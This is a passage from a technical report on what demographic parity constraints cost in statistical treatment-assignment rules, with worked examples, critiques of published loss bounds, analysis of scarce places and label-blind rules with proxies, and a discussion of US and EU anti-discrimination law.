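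- Treatment makes no difference to enough people. If 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 benefit, but another 45% of group 0 would be unaffected, the rule can treat 40% of group 0 at no loss and bring its rate up to 60%.
- Everyone benefits, or nobody does, and there is no budget. The best rule treats all of both groups or none of either. If places run short, the planner has to choose among people who would all benefit, and a gap can return.

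Treating unaffected people causes no loss only if the treatment costs nothing or its cost is left out of δ. If the analyst subtracts a cost, people who get nothing from the treatment have a negative δ. Montaseri and Gohari assume that no benefit is zero, which excludes unaffected people.

Parity can reduce the gain even when the groups have equal average benefits. In the first section's example where both averages are zero but the best rule treats 10% of one group and 50% of the other, parity reduces the gain from 0.7 to 0.5 if the groups are equal in size. Parity can also reduce the gain when the sensitive group has no influence on δ once the other characteristics are known. It has none in Kim and Zubizarreta's example, and the gap is still 68 points.

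### What makes parity expensive

The approximation contains the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss if nothing else changes. But a wide gap can produce a small loss when many people have benefits close to zero. In Kim and Zubizarreta's example, δ is half the cube of a single characteristic, and cubing moves small numbers closer to zero. With groups of equal size, exact parity reduces the gain of 1.046 by 0.048, or less than 5%. If δ were the characteristic itself, as in the bell-shaped example above, the same people would be treated as in the cubed case, both with and without the constraint, and the gap would still be 68 points. But the loss would be 32% of the gain.

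(The approximation fails for the cubed version. The density of δ at zero is infinite there, so the formula predicts no cost at all.)

The opposite happens when nobody is near zero. Suppose we keep the treatment rates and gains of the running example but bunch the benefits together:

| | Who benefits | Who is harmed | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75%, by 1.5 each | 25%, by 0.5 each | 1.125 |
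| Group 0 | 25%, by 0.5 each | 75%, by 1.5 each | 0.125 |

The average benefits are also the same as before, +1 and −1. But each decision the planner changes to narrow the gap now loses 1.5 in benefit. Exact parity reduces the gain by 0.375, or 60%, and this loss is three times as large as in the original example. A reader given only the two groups' treatment rates and average benefits could not tell these populations apart.

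The relative size of the groups matters too. If the density near zero is the same number f in both groups, the approximation simplifies to

p(1 − p) × Δ² / (2f),

which is largest when the groups are equal in size, since a small group's treatment rate is cheap to move. With the benefits of the running example, the cost is 0.125 for two equal groups, 0.08 for a split of 80% to 20%, and 0.024 for a split of 95% to 5%.

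These figures don't depend on which group is larger, but the share of the gain that is lost does. If group 1 makes up 80% of the population, the gain is 0.925 and parity reduces it by about 9%. If group 1 makes up 20%, the gain is 0.325 and parity reduces it by about 25%.

In the worst case, parity eliminates the whole gain from treatment. Suppose two groups are the same size, and treatment benefits everyone in group 1 by 1 and harms everyone in group 0 by 1. If both groups are treated at the same rate, the benefits and harms cancel. The loss can't be larger than this when the planner assigns treatment directly, because the planner can always satisfy parity by treating nobody. Zhou's planner can only encourage people to take up treatment and lacks that option, because some people take it up without encouragement. Others don't respond to encouragement. Exact parity of take-up may therefore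 be impossible, and how far the planner can narrow the gap depends on how much people differ in their response.

### How tight are the published bounds?

Three papers on treatment rules give upper bounds on the value lost. All three bounds include terms for estimation error, which shrink as the data grow, but only the part that remains matters here.

In Cui and colleagues' Theorem 2, that part is

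E|Y| × |ω| / (c₀ × c₁),

where E|Y| is the average size of the recorded outcome, c₀ is a lower limit on each group's share of the population, and c₁ is a lower limit on the probability of receiving either treatment. The bound is zero when ω is zero, which is correct. Otherwise it is loose. In the running example, with data from a coin-flip trial, both limits are at best 1/2 and ω is 0.5, so the bound is about 2 × E|Y|. If outcomes average 10, that is 20, or 160 times the true cost. Adding a constant to everyone's outcome raises the bound further without changing the loss. Even with outcomes centred so as to make E|Y| as small as these benefits allow, the bound is 1.25, which is ten times the cost and twice the entire gain.

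The bound also has the wrong units. E|Y| and ω are both in units of the outcome, so their product is in squared units, while the loss is in the original units. If the running example is in thousands of dollars and an analyst converts it to hundreds of thousands, the true loss falls by a factor of 100, to 0.00125. The most favourable bound falls by a factor of 10,000, to 0.000125, which is below the loss it is supposed to exceed. The theorem's stated conditions omit one it needs, which is a condition that fixes the scale of the outcome.

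Cui, Ji and colleagues start from a score whose sign decides the treatment. They replace each person's score with the average of the scores at the same rank in every group, weighted by the groups' population shares. If the score is δ, this treats people down to the rank where the groups' marginal benefits average to zero, so the result is the best rule under exact parity. Their bound on the loss is the largest possible outcome divided by the smallest treatment probability, multiplied by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the scores have to move to give every group the same distribution. In the running example, every score moves by 1 and the bound is at least 3, or 24 times the actual loss.

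This bound has a similar flaw. Dividing every score by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but reduces the bound to as little as 0.03, below the true loss of 0.125. The bound can also be positive when parity causes no loss, because it compares whole distributions of scores. In the example where one group has benefits of +2 or −2 and the other has benefits of +6 or −2, the distributions differ, so scores have to change even though nobody's treatment does.

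Kim and Zubizarreta's bound includes the square root of a multiplier, raised to the power 1 + α, where a larger α means that fewer benefits are near zero. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so the bound can't give a figure for a particular population. Their multiplier also differs from the ω used here because it belongs to a constraint on the groups' average estimated benefits. It can therefore be positive even when parity of decisions causes no loss.

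The effect of having few people near zero depends on what is held fixed. If the thresholds move by a given amount, fewer people near zero means fewer changed decisions and a smaller loss. This is why their bound shrinks, for a small enough multiplier, when few people are near zero. Parity instead fixes the gap that the rule has to close. With few people near zero, the thresholds have to move further to close it, and each changed decision tends to add more to the loss. Parity then causes a larger loss, as the approximation implies.

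The table compares the bounds for the running example, where the true cost is 0.125 and the whole gain is 0.625. The figures for the two papers by Cui assume a coin-flip trial and the most favourable outcomes.

| Bound | What it depends on | Running example | Always zero when parity is free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω(0) × Δ | Multiplier and unconstrained gap | 0.25 | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues | Multiplier, average size of outcomes, group shares, treatment probabilities | At least 1.25 | Yes |
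| Cui, Ji and colleagues | Distance between score distributions, largest outcome, treatment probabilities | At least 3 | No |
| Kim and Zubizarreta | Multiplier on average benefits, α, unspecified constants | No figure | No |

Both of the bounds with figures exceed the whole gain, so neither is informative: a planner can always treat nobody and lose only the whole gain. An analyst who has estimated δ has little need for a bound, because the loss can be estimated directly. The search for ω produces the constrained rule, and the estimated loss is the unconstrained rule's estimated value minus the constrained rule's.

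## Who bears the loss, and what changes when places are scarce?

When there are enough places for everyone, both groups lose from demographic parity. In the running example, parity leaves out some members of group 1 who would benefit, which lowers that group's gain per member from 1.125 to 1. It also treats some members of group 0 who are harmed, which lowers that group's gain per member from 0.125 to 0. Each group loses 0.125 per member, which is all of group 0's gain.

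Whatever the numbers, parity can't raise either group's average. The unconstrained rule treats everyone with a positive δ, which already gives each group its highest possible average. At best, one group's average stays the same. In the earlier example with many tied benefits, parity leaves group 1's decisions unchanged and treats another 40% of group 0, who lose 1 each.

Smaller groups tend to lose more per member because their thresholds move further. Suppose group 0 in the running example makes up 20% of the population. Its threshold drops to −1.6 and both treatment rates become 65%. Group 0's gain per member falls from 0.125 to −0.195, so its members would on average be better off without the programme. Group 1 loses only 0.02 per member.

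Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for a change that makes groups more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that fairness methods based on strict egalitarianism can be expected to do this in at least some cases. A medical example in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) has the same structure as the running example. An untreated patient has a utility of −0.4. Treatment raises this to 0 if the patient avoids side effects and lowers it to −0.8 otherwise, so it is worth having only if the chance of avoiding them is at least 50%. Minority patients have lower chances, and parity means treating more of them. The paper concludes that parity would likely make both groups worse off, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which repeats the example, says that it could. If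 the planner already treats exactly the patients above 50%, neither group's average can rise, so the "likely" and the "could" are unnecessary.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) reaches a stronger conclusion about a clinical case with a perfect predictor. It argues that no one has a claim to a different decision, because any departure from the predictor's decisions makes someone worse off and no one better off. This argument depends on the prediction being perfect. A patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects loses 0.08 on average from treatment, but treating such patients to achieve parity would help two in five and harm the other three.

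### The price of a place

Cui and colleagues point out that places are limited in job training and free healthcare, but their derivation has no cap. Adding one takes a second multiplier. Let θ be the price of a place, meaning the value gained per unit of extra capacity. The rule then treats a person when

δ > θ + ωψ(S),

so the thresholds are θ + ω/p in group 1 and θ − ω/(1 − p) in group 0. Their average, weighted by the groups' population shares, was zero without a cap and is now θ. If the cap leaves places unfilled, θ is zero and nothing changes.

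Treatments often cost more for some people than for others. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, considers an employment agency whose training is more expensive for people with fewer skills. The multiplier there applies to each unit of money spent, so a person's benefit has to exceed the multiplier times the cost of training them. Cerulli also requires the agency to train a minimum share of the population, which lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount, whereas parity moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions.

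Cerulli finds that ranking people by benefit per dollar can select the wrong people when costs vary and a minimum share forces the agency to treat more people than it otherwise would. Parity creates the same problem because it fixes how many people the rule treats in each group. Suppose a group has one place left and each unit of money is valued at 1 unit of benefit. One candidate would gain 1 at a cost of 0.1, and another would gain 3 at a cost of 1. The first has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, but after subtracting the cost, treating the second adds 2 and treating the first adds only 0.9.

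The method extends to several scarce treatments at once. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) uses one multiplier for each treatment's capacity and one for each pair of groups, although it imposes parity on average outcomes.

### Places for a quarter of the population

The running example has two equal-sized groups and places for 25% of people. Without parity, the best rule gives the places to the people who have the most to gain, all of whom are in group 1. With parity, it gives them to the top quarter of each group.

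| | Treated without parity | Gain per person | Treated with parity | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 0.625 |
| Group 0 | 0% | 0 | 25% | 0.125 |
| Everyone | 25% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.375 |

The price of a place is 1 in both cases. Under parity the thresholds are 2 and 0, which average 1. The overall loss is 0.125, the same as without a cap, but now only group 1 loses. Parity now transfers benefit from group 1, which loses 0.375 per member, to group 0, which gains 0.125 per member, so group 1 loses three units for each unit group 0 gains.

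Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Resource-constrained Fairness*. They agree that harming an advantaged group solely for fairness is not optimal when resources are unlimited. But when all the places are in use, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another, which they call rebalancing. Leaving places empty to achieve equality would still be levelling down.

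Rebalancing places doesn't always rebalance benefits, however. The outcome depends on how scarce the places are:

| Places | Treated without parity (group 1, group 0) | Change for group 1 | Change for group 0 | Overall loss | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20%, 0% | −0.24 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 25% | 50%, 0% | −0.375 | +0.125 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 37.5% | 62.5%, 12.5% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 21% |
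| 50% | 75%, 25% | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 20% |

Group 0 receives more places in every row. When there are places for more than 25% of people, some of the extra places go to members whom treatment harms, and above 37.5% the harm outweighs the benefit. Between 37.5% and 50%, both groups lose even though every place is filled.

For a fixed selection rate, Goethals and colleagues express the cost of fairness as the share of people swapped out multiplied by the average benefit lost per swap. The overall loss stops growing because, at selection rates from 25% to 50%, parity always moves places from 12.5% of the population, all in group 1, to an equal number of people in group 0 who benefit by 1 less on average. With fewer places there are fewer swaps, but each loses more benefit.

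They also mention a common political solution: adding places for the disadvantaged group without taking any away. If there were initially places for 25% of people, the planner could keep treating half of group 1 and add enough places to treat half of group 0. This would double the size of the programme without changing either group's average, because the added treatment would help a quarter of group 0 and harm another quarter by the same amount.

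### Scarcity can create the gap

A group can lose out on scarce places just because its records are poor. δ is an average over people who look alike on record, so the less informative a group's records are, the more its values of δ bunch around the group's mean. Few of its members then stand out as having a lot to gain. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) simulate two groups whose predicted scores differ in spread. When there are places for 1% of the population, a large majority of those selected come from the group with the wider spread. Bachmat and Livni Navon give the example of research grants, where funders know less about newly appointed academics than about established ones.

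Suppose the individual benefit δ averages zero in two groups of equal size and follows a bell curve in each, with a standard deviation of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 0. With unlimited places, the best rule treats half of each group, so requiring parity doesn't lower the total gain. With places for only 1% of people, the best rule gives group 1 about 99.9% of the places, and requiring parity lowers the total gain by about 17%.

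When treatment harms nobody, parity preserves at least a fraction of the total gain equal to the smaller group's share of the population. Even if group 1 would otherwise get every place, parity leaves it a fraction of those places equal to its population share p, and they go to the members who benefit most. Group 1 therefore keeps at least a share p of its gain, and the same reasoning applies to group 0. One of Bachmat and Livni Navon's measures of the price of fairness is the best result without the requirement divided by the best result with it. For parity between two groups of equal size, that ratio can't exceed 2 if nobody is harmed. They show that it can be unbounded under some other fairness requirements.

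### Zhou's results, and gaps that no rule can close

Zhou's planner, who can only encourage treatment, ranks people by the expected effect of encouragement, κ × δ, where κ is a person's response to encouragement. When the only constraint is a cap on encouragements, Zhou's Proposition 2 gives everyone the same cutoff, which is never below zero. Proposition 3, the formula discussed earlier for exact parity under a cap, keeps each group's cutoff at or above zero, which can break parity. If everyone complies, this floor doesn't break parity in the 25% example, because group 0's cutoff is exactly zero.

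Proposition 4 concerns parity of take-up instead, with a tolerance but no cap. A planner who also has a limited number of encouragements would combine the two and encourage a person when

κ × (δ − λψ(S)) > θ,

where λ is the parity multiplier and θ is now the price of an encouragement. θ stands outside the bracket because a reminder that changes nobody's behaviour still uses up a reminder. Scarcity therefore favours people who respond readily, even over others who would benefit more from the treatment.

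The planner cannot always close a gap in take-up between groups. Suppose 60% of group 1 would take the treatment without a reminder and 80% with one, while the figures for group 0 are 30% and 50%. If reminders never put anyone off, the planner comes closest to parity by reminding all of group 0 and none of group 1, which still leaves a gap of 10 percentage points. Doing the reverse gives the widest gap, 50 points. A cap on reminders can increase the smallest possible gap. If the groups are equal in size, everyone within a group responds alike, and there are reminders for only a quarter of the population, that gap is 20 points.

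Zhou recommends calculating this range in advance, and the 2023 conference version, *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, includes a program for doing so. The current version describes a tolerance as feasible only if it lies inside the range, but only the lower end is a real limit, because a tolerance above the upper end is too loose to have any effect.

### When the treatment is a burden

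So far this report has treated a place as worth having, at least for people with a positive δ. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* criticizes parity for assuming that a positive decision is desirable for anyone. Zhou's second case study, on supervised release with electronic monitoring before trial, is a clear exception to that assumption. Its scoring counts 100 for each missed court appearance and 20 for each person under supervision. By that measure, supervision is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a missed appearance by more than 20 percentage points. Much of the benefit goes to the courts and the public, while the person wearing the monitor bears the burden.

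In such cases the group with the higher treatment rate may be worse off. To see this, suppose that in the running example without a cap, each treated person bears a burden of 1, everyone in the population shares the benefits equally, and δ is the total benefit minus the burden.

| | Treated without parity | Net gain per person | Treated with parity | Net gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 0.375 | 50% | 0.5 |
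| Group 0 | 25% | 0.875 | 50% | 0.5 |

The overall loss is still 0.125, but parity now helps group 1, whose members had carried most of the burden. Group 0 bears the loss, even though places are not scarce. Zhou is interested in parity for this kind of reason, the worry that more supervision would fall on groups already under heavy surveillance.

### Can a planner prefer parity?

A planner who cares more about one group can prefer parity only if that group gains from it. When treatment is a benefit and places are unlimited, parity lowers the average benefit in both groups, so it is worse for any positive weights on the two groups. With places for 25% of people, a planner who counts a unit of benefit in group 0 as worth more than three units in group 1 would prefer parity to the unconstrained rule, but would prefer a rule between the two to either. At a weight of exactly three, the best rule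 treats 37.5% of group 1 and 12.5% of group 0.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes choosing the fairest rule on the Pareto frontier, the set of rules where one group's outcome can't be improved without lowering the other's. When places are unlimited and benefits have no ties, only the unconstrained rule is on that frontier. When places are scarce, a parity rule can be on it too, as in the 25% example.

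One reply is that access to a treatment matters apart from its results. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) considers free rides to court and includes a utility function in which receiving a ride is good "regardless of the outcome". If each treatment in the 25% example had an extra value of 1 for the person who received it, group 1 would lose 0.625 under parity and group 0 would gain 0.375. Group 1 would then lose about 1.7 units for each unit group 0 gained, instead of three.

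With unlimited places, the reply doesn't justify parity. Valuing access equally for everyone adds a constant to every δ. The best unconstrained rule then treats more people in both groups, and moving from that rule to parity still lowers both groups' totals. Placing a value on equality of access itself would justify parity here, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' utility function also allows for this, through a separate penalty on differences between groups.

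They also surveyed 297 Americans about a hypothetical ride programme with a fixed budget, in which Black clients lived farther from court on average and so cost more to transport. The vast majority would give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. Average preferences were similar among Democrats and Republicans, though individuals in both parties varied widely. The survey asked about spending, and equal spending isn't parity of treatment because it buys fewer rides for the group that lives farther away. Every ride in the scenario also guaranteed that its recipient would appear in court, so respondents were choosing how to divide a scarce benefit. Their answers aren't evidence that people would accept parity when it makes both groups worse off.

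## What does parity cost when the rule may not use the group label?

Setting a different threshold for each group achieves parity with the smallest loss of benefit. In the running example, this means refusing treatment to a member of group 1 with a benefit of 0.5 and giving it to a member of group 0 with a benefit of −0.5, solely because of their group membership.

Many decision-makers can't use a person's group label to assign treatment. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) cites regulations and contracts that keep sensitive attributes out of decisions, and the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions. The planner may still use the label S when designing the rule, but the rule itself can take only the other characteristics, X, as its input.

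### The best rule that sees only X

If the decision d depends only on X, everyone with the same X gets the same decision, so only averages over those people matter. Let δ̄(X) be their average benefit, and let ψ̄(X) be their average group weight:

ψ̄(X) = P(S = 1 | X)/p − P(S = 0 | X)/(1 − p).

The gain is then E[δ̄(X) · d(X)] and the treatment gap is E[ψ̄(X) · d(X)]. These have the same form as before, so the Lagrangian argument goes through unchanged. The best rule treats a person when

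δ̄(X) > ωψ̄(X).

ψ̄ is positive for characteristics that are more common in group 1, negative for those more common in group 0, and zero for those that are equally common in both. Suppose the unconstrained rule treats more of group 1, so that ω is positive. The constrained rule then lowers the threshold for people who look like members of group 0 and raises it for people who look like members of group 1, whichever group they really belong to.

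For classifiers, this result dates to *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), which showed that the best classifier under such a constraint has a threshold that varies from person to person. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) writes that threshold as a constant plus a multiple of the person's probability of belonging to the sensitive group. ψ̄ has the same form, since it equals (P(S = 1 | X) − p) / (p(1 − p)). *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also derives person-specific thresholds for several sensitive attributes at once.

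### What a proxy is worth

In a simple example, two groups are the same size, and treatment helps 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. It benefits those people by 2 each and harms everyone else by 1, and the records show whom it would help. The best unconstrained rule treats everyone it would help, for an average gain of 1.2 per person and a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups' treatment rates.

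When the rule can use the group label, the least harmful way to close the gap is to treat another 40% of group 0, each of whom loses 1 from treatment. These people are 20% of the population, so parity lowers the average benefit by 0.20.

Suppose the rule cannot use the group label and the records show only whether treatment would help each person. If the rule treats a share a of those it would help and a share b of those it would harm, the gap in treatment rates between the groups is 0.4 × (a − b). Parity therefore requires a = b, which means the rule must ignore benefit. The planner's best option is then to treat everyone, for a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.40.

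Suppose instead that the records also contain a trait, such as a hobby, that 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have. The trait is a proxy, meaning a characteristic that carries information about group membership. Within each group, it is unrelated to the benefit. People who have the trait and would be harmed by treatment make up 45% of group 0 and 5% of group 1. Treating them closes the gap exactly. They are 25% of the population, so the cost is 0.25.

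| The rule sees the benefit and… | Share of each group treated | Gain per member, group 1 | Gain per member, group 0 | Overall gain | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything (no parity) | 80%, 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | – |
| the group label | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| the proxy | 85% | 1.55 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| nothing else | 100% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The costs differ because, without the label, a treatment meant for group 0 sometimes goes to someone in group 1, which widens the gap. The planner has to treat more people to reduce the gap by the same amount. The cost per unit of gap reduction is 0.5 with the label, 0.625 with the proxy and 1 with neither. In this example, hiding the label leaves both groups worse off, including the one with the lower treatment rate.

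The proxy rule wrongly treats the people who have the hobby and whom treatment harms. Some of them are in group 1, and parity gave no reason to treat them. Within group 0, two people whom treatment would harm equally now get different decisions because only one has the hobby.

Everyone who would benefit is treated in this version, but that changes when places are scarce. With places for 60% of the population, parity costs 0.30 with the label and about 0.40 with the proxy. The label rule still treats everyone in group 0 who would benefit. In both groups, the proxy rule turns away about 38% of the people who would benefit but lack the trait. In group 0, those turned away are nearly one in ten of all the people who would benefit, while the rule treats other members of the group whom treatment harms.

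### When the benefit gives the group away

If X carries no information about the group, parity sacrifices no benefit, because ψ̄ is zero for everyone and every rule treats both groups at the same rate. Menon and Williamson trace the trade-off to how closely the probability of the outcome of interest aligns with the probability of belonging to the sensitive group. The loss is large when X reveals the group only through the benefit, because the planner then can't adjust for the group without also disturbing assignment by benefit.

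Closing even a small gap can be very costly in that case. Suppose the treatment in the example instead helps 61% of group 1 and 59% of group 0, and the records show only who would benefit. The unconstrained gap is two percentage points. Closing it costs 0.01 with the label, but without the label the planner must again treat everyone, which costs 0.40 and raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 20.

Hou and Zhang prove a general result of this kind for classifiers. If the rule can use the label, the multiplier stays below a fixed limit however small the tolerance. If it can't, then for every tolerance there are populations in which the multiplier is on the order of one divided by the tolerance. They show this for equality of opportunity, which compares selection rates only among people with a positive outcome, but the 61% and 59% example behaves the same way. Allowing some slack helps in practice,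 since a tolerance of two percentage points would remove the loss from parity here.

Hiding the label can also scramble the order in which people get treated. Suppose that in the running example the rule sees each person's δ and nothing else. Benefits above 1 occur only in group 1 and benefits below −1 only in group 0, so δ reveals the group at both ends and says nothing about it in the middle. The best rule under exact parity has ω = 1:

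| Benefit δ | Who has it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Group 1 | Treat |
| 1 to 2 | Group 1 | Don't treat |
| 0 to 1 | Both groups | Treat |
| −1 to 0 | Both groups | Don't treat |
| −2 to −1 | Group 0 | Treat |
| −3 to −2 | Group 0 | Don't treat |

The best rule available under these constraints treats half of each group, as parity requires. The gain is 0.25, so the cost is 0.375, three times the cost when the rule may use the label. The rule treats someone in group 1 who would gain 0.5 but not someone in the same group who would gain 1.5, which an administrator would find very hard to defend publicly.

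Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this is a general hazard for numerical predictions. The best prediction that satisfies parity without using the label depends on the ordinary prediction and a quantity proportional to ψ̄. In general it doesn't preserve the ranking of people within a group. They conclude that such a rule indirectly treats the groups differently, because it relies on an estimate of the label it may not use.

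They also describe an oddity in classification. In some populations, the best label-blind classifier accepts some people under a harder standard whom it rejected under an easier one, even though fewer people pass overall. For treatments, this would mean that a person turned down when the treatment is cheap could qualify once it becomes more expensive.

### Is hidden differential treatment worse than open differential treatment?

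In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that reducing disparities in outcomes between groups does require treating the groups differently. They criticize methods that use the group label to train a classifier but withhold it when the classifier makes decisions. These methods are meant to equalize selection rates without treating the groups differently.

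Lipton and colleagues start from the extreme case where the label can be calculated exactly from X. Any rule that uses the label can then be rewritten to use only X, with the same decisions for everyone, so banning the label as an input changes only the formula. In the more common case, X reveals the label only in part, and the rule helps or hurts people according to how typical of their group they look. They also prove that if two rules select the same share of each group, a label-blind rule can never be more accurate than the best rule with group thresholds.

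One illustration is a simulated hiring problem with 2,000 candidates. Past employers hired on work experience alone, and men average 11 years of it while women average 5. The data also include hair length, which had no influence on hiring. A label-blind method nearly equalizes the hiring rates by favoring candidates with long hair. Compared with hiring on experience alone, several women with more than 12 years of experience are now rejected because their hair is short, and several less experienced men with long hair are now hired.

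They repeat the exercise with about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other characteristics predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, the label-blind method took places away from 43 applicants, five of them women, each with characteristics more typical of the men.

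These experiments are convincing evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how much is lost by hiding the label, because the comparison method only approximates parity. On one public income data set, it left the ratio of selection rates at 29%, slightly lower than the 31% of an unconstrained classifier. Group thresholds reached 52.9% at the same accuracy. Some of that difference must come from a poor algorithm, and the best label-blind rule would presumably have done better.

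Lipton and colleagues also worry about incentives. A planner who can't use the label gains by collecting data that predict the group, even if those data don't help predict the outcome. In the earlier example, adding the hobby to the records saves 0.15 although the hobby has no connection to the benefit.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the worry about incentives, warning that a label-blind method may amplify the injustice it is supposed to correct. In the admissions case, such a method can approach parity by favouring applicants in fields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields with more men, such as machine learning. This puts women who apply to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

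A label-blind rule can be used when nobody knows an applicant's group. It also guarantees that two people with identical records get identical decisions, and some people will value that guarantee even if the rule produces less benefit. But the guarantee means less if the planner chose which information to record because that information reveals the group.

### Short trees and other limits on the rule

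Hiding the group label is one way to restrict the policy class, the set of rules the planner may choose from. Agencies may also want the rule to be a points system that a caseworker can add up by hand, or a short decision tree, which sorts people with a few yes-or-no questions.

Any such limit lowers the best value that is attainable, or leaves it unchanged, both with and without parity, so the cost of parity can move either way. The 80% and 40% example shows both directions if everyone who gives the same answers must get the same decision:

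- A tree with two questions can ask whether treatment would help and, if not, whether the person has the trait. This is the proxy rule, and parity costs 0.25.
- A tree with one question can't combine the two. Its best unconstrained rule treats the people who would benefit, but under parity it has to treat everyone, so the cost rises to 0.40.
- A tree that may ask only about the trait treats everyone even without the constraint, because the average benefit is positive with the trait and without it. Parity costs nothing.

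In the last case, the gain is only 0.8. The planner loses 0.4 by choosing such a crude tree and nothing more by imposing parity. When a study reports a small loss from parity under simple rules, the reason may therefore be only that the rules were too simple to produce much of a gap. It helps to report the loss from simplicity and the loss from parity separately.

A seemingly sensible restriction can reduce the gain more than any other. If the planner responds to the scrambled rule in the running example by requiring that people with larger benefits always come first, the rule must have a single cutoff for everyone. Exact parity then allows only treating everyone or treating no one, and the entire gain of 0.625 disappears.

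Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, try to achieve parity with a readable decision tree when assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to job programmes. They adjust people's characteristics so that these no longer depend on the sensitive attributes, fit a tree, and then translate it back into the original units. They find that parity lowers average employment chances only slightly. They compare against an interpretable policy that ignores fairness, so this result measures the loss from parity only among interpretable policies.

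The translation step matters for anyone who hopes to avoid group thresholds. The adjustment draws mainly on methods that align the groups' distributions while keeping each person's rank within their group. If a tree splits on whether someone's earnings are in the top half for their own group, the rank cutoff is the same for every group, but the cutoff in francs differs. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing each person's group, even though the group isn't a variable in the tree.

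Zhou also restricts practical policies to X in most cases, and reports that small changes to simple scorecards could more than halve current disparities in supervised release with comparatively little loss of value. That loss is measured against current practice, which may not be the best scorecard. A planner who starts from an inefficient rule can sometimes reduce the gap and improve outcomes at the same time, so a small loss against current practice doesn't show that the loss would also be small against the best scorecard.

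### Does the law require parity?

Cui and colleagues cite two US statutes, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, to support their claim that the law requires parity. Cui, Ji and colleagues similarly say that a rule admitting far more men than women to a simulated training programme "violates the relevant fairness laws". Neither statute requires parity, and parts of both are obstacles to setting different thresholds for different groups.

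US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect of a neutral practice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both in employment. As under the EEOC guidelines, an employer can defend unequal selection rates by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Title VII also expressly says that it doesn't require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance between groups. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For a hiring test, the best rule under parity would use something close to these prohibited group-specific cutoffs.

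The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against credit applicants but does not address equal approval rates. The regulation that implements it generally bars lenders from considering race or sex, so a lender could set a separate threshold for each group only under an exception.

Recent changes have mostly moved federal policy further from parity. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June, the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that Title VII sets the same standard of proof for majority-group members as for everyone else, which matters to those excluded by a higher threshold. In December, the Justice Department repealed its regulations applying disparate impact to organizations that receive its funding. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion against the EEOC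 guidelines, described earlier, moved policy in the same direction. None of these changes repeals the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and the opinion doesn't bind the courts.

Regulations issued in 2024 required health care providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The regulations didn't require equal treatment rates, but they exposed any tool with a separate threshold for each group to scrutiny.

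EU law does not require parity either. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Unequal rates are therefore lawful if they can be justified in this way. The directive permits positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited what that can include. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for promotion, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted one that allowed a male candidate's individual circumstances to tip the balance. A fixed lower threshold for one group looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. Cui and colleagues cite legal scholarship that finds conditional parity, which compares people only within categories such as income bands, consistent with EU principles, but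 this does not mean that EU law requires it.

Hiding the label doesn't settle whether a rule is legal. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that label-blind methods fit the reasoning of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results, but the Court left room to consider such patterns while designing a test. Lipton and colleagues also point out that disparate treatment includes intentional discrimination through proxies, and that a rule that reconstructs the label should be no less suspect than one that uses it openly. A planner who adds a trait to the records because group 0 tends to have it would have trouble explaining that choice without mentioning the group.

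## How is a parity-constrained rule learned from data?

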